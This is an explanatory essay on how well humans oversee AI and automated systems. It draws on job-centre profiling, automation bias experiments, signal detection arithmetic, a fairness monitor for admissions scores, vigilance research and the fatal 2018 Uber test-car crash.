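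The clerks had several reasons to accept a result. According to AlgorithmWatch, most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software recorded each time a clerk refused a result, which Delobelle and colleagues describe as a way of monitoring the staff. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same scheme, identifies factors in policy, organisation, professionalism and technology that shaped the clerks' oversight. Earlier research, according to the study, had concentrated on people's cognitive tendency to over-rely on machines and neglected their working conditions.

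Clerks also differed in ways that the low rate doesn't show. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, but others used its result as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. Clerks chose many of the answers that the software scored, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some used this to influence the result. These clerks changed the outcome without an override, so the official rate understates how much power clerks had, at least those willing to use it this way.

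Overriding an AI system more often can worsen outcomes. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service. Software recommended whether each jobseeker should search for work independently or join a support programme, and the caseworkers overrode its recommendation about 13% of the time. The booking system matched jobseekers with caseworkers roughly at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who often overrode the software with those who seldom did. More frequent overrides led to lower employment on average. Only about a fifth of the caseworkers did better than the software at reserving independent search for people who would find work without a programme.

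The Swedish caseworkers may have had aims other than employment, and Rambjer finds some evidence that they did. The 13% also partly reflects the rules. A caseworker needed a committee's approval to move someone into one type of programme against the recommendation, and had to record a reason for moving someone out of it. No single record contained the caseworkers' decisions, so Rambjer inferred many of them from whether the person started a programme within three months. A delayed start might therefore look like an override.

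In both countries, a clerk had to complete each decision, so the clerks were gates in Baum and Laux's sense. People who watch a system that runs without them may override it at different rates.

### What a low rate can mean

A short calculation explains why an override rate reveals so little. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are faulty, *h* the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of sound outputs that she overrides by mistake. The override rate *r* is then:

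r = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The logs give us *r*, but the other three quantities are unknown. Here are three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 admissions scores and override ten:

| Reviewer | Faulty scores | Faulty scores overridden | Sound scores overridden | Override rate | Faulty scores left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| David | 200 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 190 |
| Elif | 200 | 2 | 8 | 1% | 198 |

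Clara, David and Elif have identical override rates, but they are not equally effective. Clara reviews good software perfectly, David catches 5% of the faults in bad software, and Elif does no better than someone who picks ten scores at random.

If we learn only that David left 190 faulty scores in place, we don't know which condition he lacked. He may have noticed only ten faults, which would be a lack of epistemic access. He may have noticed all 200 but had time to correct only ten, which would be a lack of causal power. Or he may have had time to correct them all but not wanted the trouble.

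Clerks at Polish job centres accepted some profiles that they knew were wrong, Delobelle and colleagues report, so ignorance can't explain those cases. High accuracy probably doesn't explain the clerks' agreement with the software either, because the ministry had tuned the scoring formula to produce groups of roughly predetermined sizes, without a statistical analysis of what unemployed people needed. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch.

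A university could find out which explanation applies by slipping scores it knows are faulty into the reviewer's normal workload and privately asking her what she thinks of each. If she thinks the faulty scores are sound, she lacks knowledge. If she corrects them but the committee still receives the old ones, she lacks power. If she recognises the faults but leaves them alone, someone has to ask her why, and she has to feel safe enough to answer honestly. Wilson and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, in which researchers survey how often people override AI systems and observe them at work.

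## Can the overseer tell when and how to intervene?

A working override helps only a reviewer who knows which scores to use it on. Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues both describe what an overseer has to understand. For the admissions software, their lists come to roughly this:

- what the software is doing and what state it is in, such as whether it has loaded this year's test results
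- where it tends to fail, and what its inputs mean, so that the reviewer can tell an applicant with no grades from one with bad grades
- what could go wrong, for whom, and what the university would lose by ignoring the scores
- which interventions she has
- what each intervention would lead to, and which result would be best.

She needs only enough of this knowledge to do her job, so she can do without any fact that wouldn't change her choice of action. For example, she doesn't need to know whether the software counted missing grades as zeros or filled in an average, though the engineer who has to repair it does.

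The overseer doesn't have to be certain that a score is faulty before rechecking it. If missing a faulty score is nine times as bad as rechecking a sound one, a recheck is worthwhile whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 10%.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer's task with signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the system's output. Each time the reviewer looks at a score, one of four things happens:

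| | Reviewer flags the score | Reviewer leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Score is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Score is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The theory distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might miss a fault. She may have low sensitivity, meaning that faulty and sound scores look much the same to her, or a high response threshold, meaning that she wants a lot of evidence before she flags anything. Training might fix low sensitivity, but it won't help a reviewer who already suspects the right scores and doesn't flag them.

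Suppose the software produces 1,000 scores, of which 50 are faulty. If the reviewer flags 80% of the faulty scores and 10% of the rest, she flags 40 faulty scores and 95 sound ones, so only 40 of her 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

Now suppose the software company fixes most of the faults, leaving 10 in every 1,000 scores. The same reviewer, working just as well as before, gets 8 hits and 99 false alarms. Only about 7% of her flags are right. In the symbols of the earlier override formula, with *h* as the hit rate and *f* as the false alarm rate, the proportion of correct flags is:

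e × h ÷ (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

As *e*, the share of faulty scores, shrinks, false alarms come to far outnumber hits. A manager who saw only the flags might conclude that the reviewer had become worse at her job, when the software had improved.

She could raise her threshold, but she would pay for it in missed faults. If the evidence she perceives follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound scores and one for faulty scores, her sensitivity is the distance between their peaks. For hit and false alarm rates of 80% and 10% the distance is about 2.1 standard deviations. Keeping it fixed and moving only the threshold gives these results for the original 1,000 scores:

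| Threshold | Faulty scores caught (of 50) | Sound scores flagged (of 950) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26 | 19 | 58% |
| Medium | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Low | 48 | 300 | 14% |

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged score. If a colleague spends fifteen minutes rechecking it, the medium threshold adds about 34 hours of work for the university, which may be worthwhile to catch 40 faults. If a new score replaces it outright, 95 applicants with sound scores get new ones that may be worse. Only greater sensitivity would let the reviewer catch more faults without raising more false alarms.

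### Getting the right information

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection and name three preconditions for success. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

Availability fails if the written school reports are in a database the reviewer can't open, or if a warning arrives after the committee has met. Detection fails if the screen shows that the grades are missing, but in small grey type among forty other entries. People also miss more when they are tired or bored. Interpretation fails if the reviewer notices the blank but assumes the applicant forgot to send her grades.

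All three failures leave the same faulty score in place, but each needs a different fix. Giving the reviewer more data would help with the missing reports, but it would probably make the crowded screen worse. For errors of interpretation, Gaube and colleagues suggest training, clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on past decisions. Feedback is hard to give in admissions because a university seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

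### Why unfairness is harder to see

If the software has recorded a grade average of 3.9 as 2.9, the reviewer can open the transcript and find the mistake. Unfairness may not be visible in any one file. Suppose the software rejects 60 of 100 applicants from schools without grades, and 30 of 100 equally qualified applicants from other schools. The software is clearly treating the first group unfairly, but half of those 60 applicants might have been rejected anyway, and the reviewer can't tell which half from any single file. Someone has to add up the cases to see the pattern, so Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of monitoring to people who study aggregate data over days or weeks.

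Even with all the data, people can disagree about whether a result is unfair. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes several common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the system to select the same proportion of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to select the same proportion of the *qualified* people in each group.

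Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can conflict. If one group of 100 applicants has 60 qualified people and another has 30, software that admits exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equality of opportunity but admits 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. Admitting 45% of each group would satisfy demographic parity, but the software would have to turn away 15 qualified applicants from the first group and admit 15 unqualified applicants from the second. A reviewer who believes in demographic parity will report the original software as unfair, and a colleague who believes in equality of opportunity will call that report a false alarm.

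Langer and colleagues therefore hold that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well overseers detect unfairness. It isn't obvious who should choose it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a provider of hiring software whose technical documents set minimum selection rates for minority groups, and ask whether the deployer's overseer would have to follow that interpretation of fairness. They think the lack of a settled "unbiased true outcome" also makes it much harder to show that a system has unduly influenced an overseer.

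### Following wrong advice

The calculation above assumed that the reviewer's hit rate stays at 80% whatever the software does. In practice, seeing the software's output can change her judgment. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the system fails to flag and to accept wrong outputs they could have rejected.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with an AI suggestion beside each image. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

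These drops somewhat overstate the harm, because the correct suggestions presumably helped, and the radiologists might not have reached 80% without them. It is also not certain that automation is to blame. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried.

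In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI help. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half of them. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. But when judging whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, the experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of those changes, 38 turned a correct judgement into a wrong one and 29 corrected a wrong one.

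Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may just be experts changing their minds about images close to the 25% line.

There were 19 of these reversals with the time limit and 19 without it, but the limit raised their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points.

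Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in or knowledge of the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies of experts working in their own field did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some.

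The size of the problem seems to depend heavily on how the work is set up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A university can make sure that rejecting a score takes no more clicks than accepting it, though it can't do much about its reviewers' attitudes.

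### Anchoring, and judging first

Anchoring is a related effect in which the first figure a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score makes the judge more aware of information in the file that suggests a high risk and less aware of the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the pull by modelling each expert's final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's. The expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Leaving out the model's constant term, an expert who had first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at:

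0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6

That is enough to cross the 25% line. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

Averaging an estimate with advice is sensible if the two are independent and about equally good. But the experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own better or worse. Those with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, moved less.

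An obvious remedy, suggested earlier, is to withhold the score until the reviewer has formed her own view. Sterz and colleagues also mention a milder version, in which people must think about a case for some time before making a final decision. This seems to partly reduce anchoring but also to make people like the system less. The pathology experiment was not a fair test of judging first. All the experts had made their own estimates first and still moved almost halfway to the AI's, but they had made them two weeks earlier and may have forgotten them. A fair test would compare them with a group that saw the AI's estimate from the start.

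Judging first has another advantage, which is that it makes over-reliance measurable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on a task of identifying aircraft. People gave an answer, saw advice, and could then switch, and a switch to wrong advice counted as automation bias. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible results when the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

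| First judgement | AI advice | Person keeps first judgement | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

If the overseer's first judgement matches the AI's advice, the record doesn't show whether the overseer relied on that advice, even when both are wrong. The record is still much more informative than an override rate.

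Judging first takes time. A reviewer who judges every application from scratch saves the university no work, so this approach is probably practical only for a random sample or for the most consequential cases.

### Do explanations help?

In 2024 there seemed to be little evidence that a system's explanations of its outputs help people see when it has gone wrong, although many developers hope they do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the results.

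Their main finding was that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The same researchers have since built an automated version of the analysis that updates itself, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with its predecessor, so its similar results are close to a replication. The effects in this table are in standard deviations:

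| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

Only 171 of the 1,955 newer effect sizes could be used to compare the human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. That comparison matters for oversight because an overseer has to improve on the system running unsupervised. The 2024 analysis suggests that this is more likely when people alone outperform the AI. In those cases, the combination beat both by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made performance worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

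One experiment in that analysis used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In almost all of the experiments in the analysis, a person made every final decision after seeing the AI's input, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who watches a system and occasionally steps in.

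The newer result on explanations is less of a reversal than it seems. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. An explanation can also improve people's results without helping them catch any errors, by leading them to agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

To find out which is happening, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) does this for people who checked factual claims with an AI assistant, using claims on which the AI had low confidence. Most forms of assistance improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. The exception was showing people only the AI's search results and the evidence it had gathered, without its verdict. This improved accuracy when the AI was right and made little difference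 when it was wrong (64.0% with the evidence, 61.5% without).

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two most likely answers to difficult questions. They did much better on the 46 questions where the AI's own answer was right, but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 where it was wrong. The questions the AI gets wrong matter most for an overseer. A reviewer might therefore do better with a screen that sets out the relevant parts of an application than with one that presents arguments for a score.

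Daish and colleagues tested explanations aimed specifically at fairness. Forty-eight people without expertise made parole decisions unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied from person to person. The average gap between the shares of Black and white prisoners denied parole was 27 percentage points unaided, 19 with recommendations alone and 14 with the chart added. Agreement with the AI barely changed, and accuracy stayed at about 60%.

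Chance could account for these gaps, so they may not show that explanations help. Participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with AI and 32 with the charts, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. Someone with no bias who tossed a coin for every prisoner would on average show gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers didn't matter, but the gaps they found resemble the coin-toss gaps enough to raise doubt. They had also generated the bias charts at random, so the charts contained no information that could have helped anyone spot a bad recommendation.

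### A monitor for unfair scores

A tool can flag suspicious scores for the overseer instead of explaining the software. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed one for an imaginary university that uses software to score applicants to its doctoral programme. The software bases each score on the rank of the applicant's last university, their grade average and a test result. An employee called Unica has to reject everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with how the software scored them.

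The idea behind the monitor is that similar applicants should get similar scores. It works like this:

1. Before the season starts, someone defines how to measure the distance between two applicants and between two scores. They also choose a function *f*, which gives the largest difference in scores that is acceptable for applicants a given distance apart.
2. An application *i* arrives, and the software *P* gives it the score *P(i)*.
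3. The monitor invents other applicants *i′*, runs the software on them and compares the scores. It steers its search towards invented applicants who are likely to break the rule: distance between *P(i)* and *P(i′)* ≤ *f*(distance between *i* and *i′*).
4. If it finds one who breaks the rule, it alerts Unica, who investigates and decides what to do.

Suppose the university allows two applicants' scores to differ by two points for each unit of distance between them. A real applicant scores 41. An invented applicant has the same grades and test result but comes from a university ranked one place higher, which puts the two applicants one unit apart. The invented applicant scores 60. The rule allows a difference of 2 points and the actual difference is 19, so Unica gets an alert.

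An overseer can't see unfairness in a single file, and the monitor partly solves this by providing a comparison. The monitor also works without access to the software's inner workings, which companies often keep secret. Biewer and colleagues adapted the method from their work on diesel cars whose software switched off exhaust cleaning outside official tests.

The monitor relies on the similarity measure it is given. If the software marks down everyone from schools without grades, and the measure treats those applicants as very different from everyone else, the monitor will compare them mostly with each other and miss the problem. Someone has to decide in advance that the two kinds of applicant count as similar, which again means choosing a fairness standard. The monitor tests fairness between individuals, so the university would still need to compare results across groups. And if unfair scores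 are rare, many of the alerts may be false alarms, for the same reason that most of the reviewer's flags were wrong.

### Learning to think like the system

The experiments above lasted hours or weeks, but an overseer may work with the same system for years. Baum and Laux worry about how working with a system for that long affects the overseer's judgement. They distinguish complementary intelligence, where a person could have reached the same judgement without the system, from hybrid intelligence, where the judgement depends on how the system represents the situation. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display is a clear example of hybrid intelligence.

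Their more troubling example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. She can change the system's priorities or step in when it misses something. Over time, she learns from the system which changes in a patient's condition look dangerous. Eventually she assesses patients much as the system does, even when she overrides it, so an override doesn't prove that she is judging independently.

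A check is most useful when the checker and the system make different mistakes. Suppose the system overlooks 10% of dangerous cases and a clinician, judging independently, overlooks 20%. Together they overlook only 2%. If she has come to overlook the same cases as the system, they overlook 10%, and her supervision catches nothing the system missed.

The example is hypothetical, and Baum and Laux don't measure how often such a change occurs. A clinician could also get better at her job by learning real warning signs from a good system. Both effects could well occur in the same person. A hospital could look for the harmful effect by having clinicians assess some past cases without the system and checking whether long-term users increasingly miss the same patients the system missed.

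Baum and Laux suggest two remedies for overseers who are too close to a process, and both seem to apply here. An organisation can have a second overseer, who has not worked with the system, review its overall results. It can also design the interface to show when the overseer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark, provided that the benchmark doesn't come from the same system.

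## Can the overseer stay attentive and act on their own judgement?

A reviewer who has a working override and knows how to use it may still leave a faulty score in place because she wasn't paying attention. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a lack of self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. An overseer with self-control is in the right state of mind, free to act and able to stay attentive.

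### Distraction, exhaustion and coercion

Lapses of attention can come from the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. This person may be healthy, sober and well rested, so more sleep wouldn't help. Employers can use shorter hours or drug tests to address exhaustion and intoxication, which impair people in any job, however interesting.

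Coercion is different again, because it can leave a person's attention intact, so breaks and alarms won't help. A dean might tell the reviewer to leave a low score alone or lose her job. Sterz and colleagues don't mention coercion by name, and on a literal reading of their definition she still has self-control, because she can decide to correct the score and then do it. But they also require overseers to be free in their actions "in a relevant sense", which suggests that a serious enough threat removes self-control. That is surely right for someone with a gun to their head. A reviewer who only faces extra paperwork is still free, and the Polish clerks who feared their supervisors were somewhere in between.

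Self-control is distinct from the other conditions. An alert, sober reviewer who has no override and no idea that a score is wrong has self-control, but neither causal power nor epistemic access. Losing self-control while keeping the other two is harder, since a sleeping reviewer can't notice a fault or intervene. Sterz and colleagues think that causal power and epistemic access depend on self-control but not the reverse. That seems too strong, because a lack of power can also weaken self-control. A reviewer who learns that the committee ignores her corrections will probably stop concentrating.

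### Hitting the stop button by reflex

Sterz and colleagues count a worker who slams a robot's stop button with milliseconds to spare as making a real decision. They also consider the opposite view, that the worker's hand simply jerked towards the button. On that view, he lacked self-control because he decided nothing, so he was not an effective overseer even though he prevented an injury.

They suggest that readers who find this result odd could change "can" to "could" in the definition. The worker didn't decide in those milliseconds, but perhaps he could have with more time. They keep "can" because "could" brings in an idealisation that they don't want to discuss. With "could", they would also have to make an exception for reflexes in their formula that equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Another difficulty with "could" is that a sleeping guard could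 also have decided to press the button if he had been awake. Anyone who adopts the new wording has to say which imagined changes to the situation are allowed.

Sterz and colleagues explain in a footnote to the definition that by self-control they mean "guidance control", a term from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, people guide an action if it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons. We can therefore judge the worker's reflex by asking what he would have done in a slightly different situation. If he would have hit the button for a person in the robot's path but not for a cardboard box, his reflex was responding to a reason. If any loud noise would have made him flinch and hit the button, he only stopped the robot by luck.

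### Watching for something that rarely happens

Research on lapses of attention began during the Second World War, when British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that meant a German submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, the crews were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

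In Mackworth's Clock Test, people watched a pointer move round a simulated display in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

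The size of the decline varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared per hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

Several features of a task affect how well people do, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*:

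- People detect fewer signals when signals are rare, or when they can't predict when or where one will appear.
- They also do worse when more events of any kind go by each minute, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same.
- Brief or faint signals are easier to miss.

The effect of workload is less clear. When people watched three displays at once, their performance began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly fell over several hours, although people still missed many signals. A little extra mental demand seems to help, but more than a little makes performance worse.

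Researchers also disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, people might become less sensitive to the signal, or they might want more evidence before they report one. *The vigilance decrement* adds a simpler possibility, that people stop looking some of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the other two. For example, a monitor might catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound cases while she is watching. If she then looks away a quarter of the time, her overall rates fall to 60% and 7.5%. The standard formulas then give a sensitivity of 1.7 instead of 2.1 and a more cautious threshold, although neither changed while she was watching.

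The distinction matters to an employer because a clearer display may help an overseer whose sensitivity is falling, but it won't help one who is looking away from it.

These findings apply better to some overseers than to others. A radar blip or a pedestrian is visible for only seconds, so an overseer who looks away misses it. An admissions score stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, so she can take a break without missing anything. Her main risk is probably exhaustion late in a long day.

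### Supervising a car that drives itself

Many drivers now do a vigilance task, because in a partially automated car the software steers and controls the speed while the driver has to watch it and take over when necessary. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* cites an estimate that 60% of new cars sold in 2025 would have such a system. *Underload on the Road* points out that this work closely matches the conditions for a vigilance decrement, with long drives, little to do and few events that need a response.

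Experiments in driving simulators give some support to this comparison. In *Mind the road*, people responded to hazards while either driving manually or supervising a partially automated car. Their responses slowed slightly over time with the automation and stayed about the same in manual driving. But neither time nor the type of driving had a significant effect overall, whereas earlier experiments had found clearer declines. The effect seems real but modest, at least in a simulator, where people know they are being studied.

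On real roads, bored drivers may also stop paying attention altogether and do something else. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, people in a vigilance decrement are vulnerable to distraction as well as drowsiness, and a driver in this state is likely to turn to some other activity.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the software, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

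The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at nearly 45 miles per hour. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgement. This is what happened in the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
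| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
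| 0.02 | Software disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber added the one-second delay before braking to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The software gave the operator no warning when the delay began.

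Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Footage from a camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article on the Herzberg case, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. An instant response was therefore unnecessary, provided the driver was already watching.

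In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, KTNV's *backup driver in self driving uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

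### Which conditions did the safety driver meet?

Vasquez had causal power for most of the car's approach. She could take control at any moment by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. By the time she looked up, she had about one second left and could no longer avoid the collision.

She also had much of the general knowledge she needed. She had completed at least three weeks of training, in which operators practised with pedestrian dummies, and had travelled this route 73 times with the software in control. But she didn't know that Herzberg was in front of her. The street lights were bright enough and nothing blocked her view, so the only reason was that she wasn't looking.

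It is less clear whether she lacked self-control. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She'd had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before and had been driving for only about 45 minutes. A police expert saw no grounds for a drug test, and Uber didn't require one, though it should have under its own policy. Nothing suggests she couldn't put the phone away, so on a literal reading of the definition she had self-control but did not use it.

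The NTSB nevertheless describes her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. Sterz and colleagues say that a similar process, "learned carelessness", could count either as a problem of self-control or as intentions that no longer fit the role. The second description seems more accurate here, though there is no sign that she wished anyone harm. People don't choose to let their minds drift, but Vasquez had started streaming before the car reached a public road, and she knew that Uber prohibited phones.

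Uber had removed much of what might have made up for an inattentive operator. Its test cars had carried two people until autumn 2017, when the company gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's.

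### Is it the person or the job?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability. One board member, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that people are notoriously poor monitors.

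To tell whether a lapse in attention comes from the person or the job, we can imagine other trained people doing the same work. If nearly all of them would also lose focus, the employer can't solve the problem by hiring someone else, and the job fails as oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat their bored fleet monitor this way, judging the oversight ineffective even though the boredom isn't a character flaw.

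The vigilance research suggests that almost anyone in Vasquez's position would have become less attentive on that route, but not that almost anyone would have watched television. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked recordings only after someone had reported a problem, so the figure doesn't show how common phone use was.

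Experience also makes carelessness look safe. If an emergency like this one came up once in 50,000 trips, an operator who had made 73 trips would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of meeting one. She could have watched television on every trip and concluded that it did no harm. Uber could judge the risk better because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times in total.

It was therefore reasonable for a court to hold Vasquez responsible and for Uber to redesign the job. Despite Uber's failures, she chose to watch a show and could have avoided doing so, but punishing her doesn't make the next operator more attentive on an empty road.

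### What keeps people attentive

Breaks have some of the oldest evidence behind them. Mackworth found that a half-hour break or a telephone call in the middle of the task could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it. Telling people how they were doing also helped. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that reminders to stay alert are a poor main safeguard.

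Shift length matters less than one might expect. After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two. These limits may prevent exhaustion, but most of the vigilance decrement happens within the first half-hour, and Vasquez had been driving for less than an hour when the car crashed.

An employer can also make signals more frequent. People detect more of them when they are frequent, and people who have trained with frequent signals do better later even if signals become rare. The planted faulty scores suggested earlier as a test could therefore also serve as practice, if the university told the reviewer afterwards which ones she had missed. She would probably raise more false alarms too, because people who expect more signals report more, including some that aren't there.

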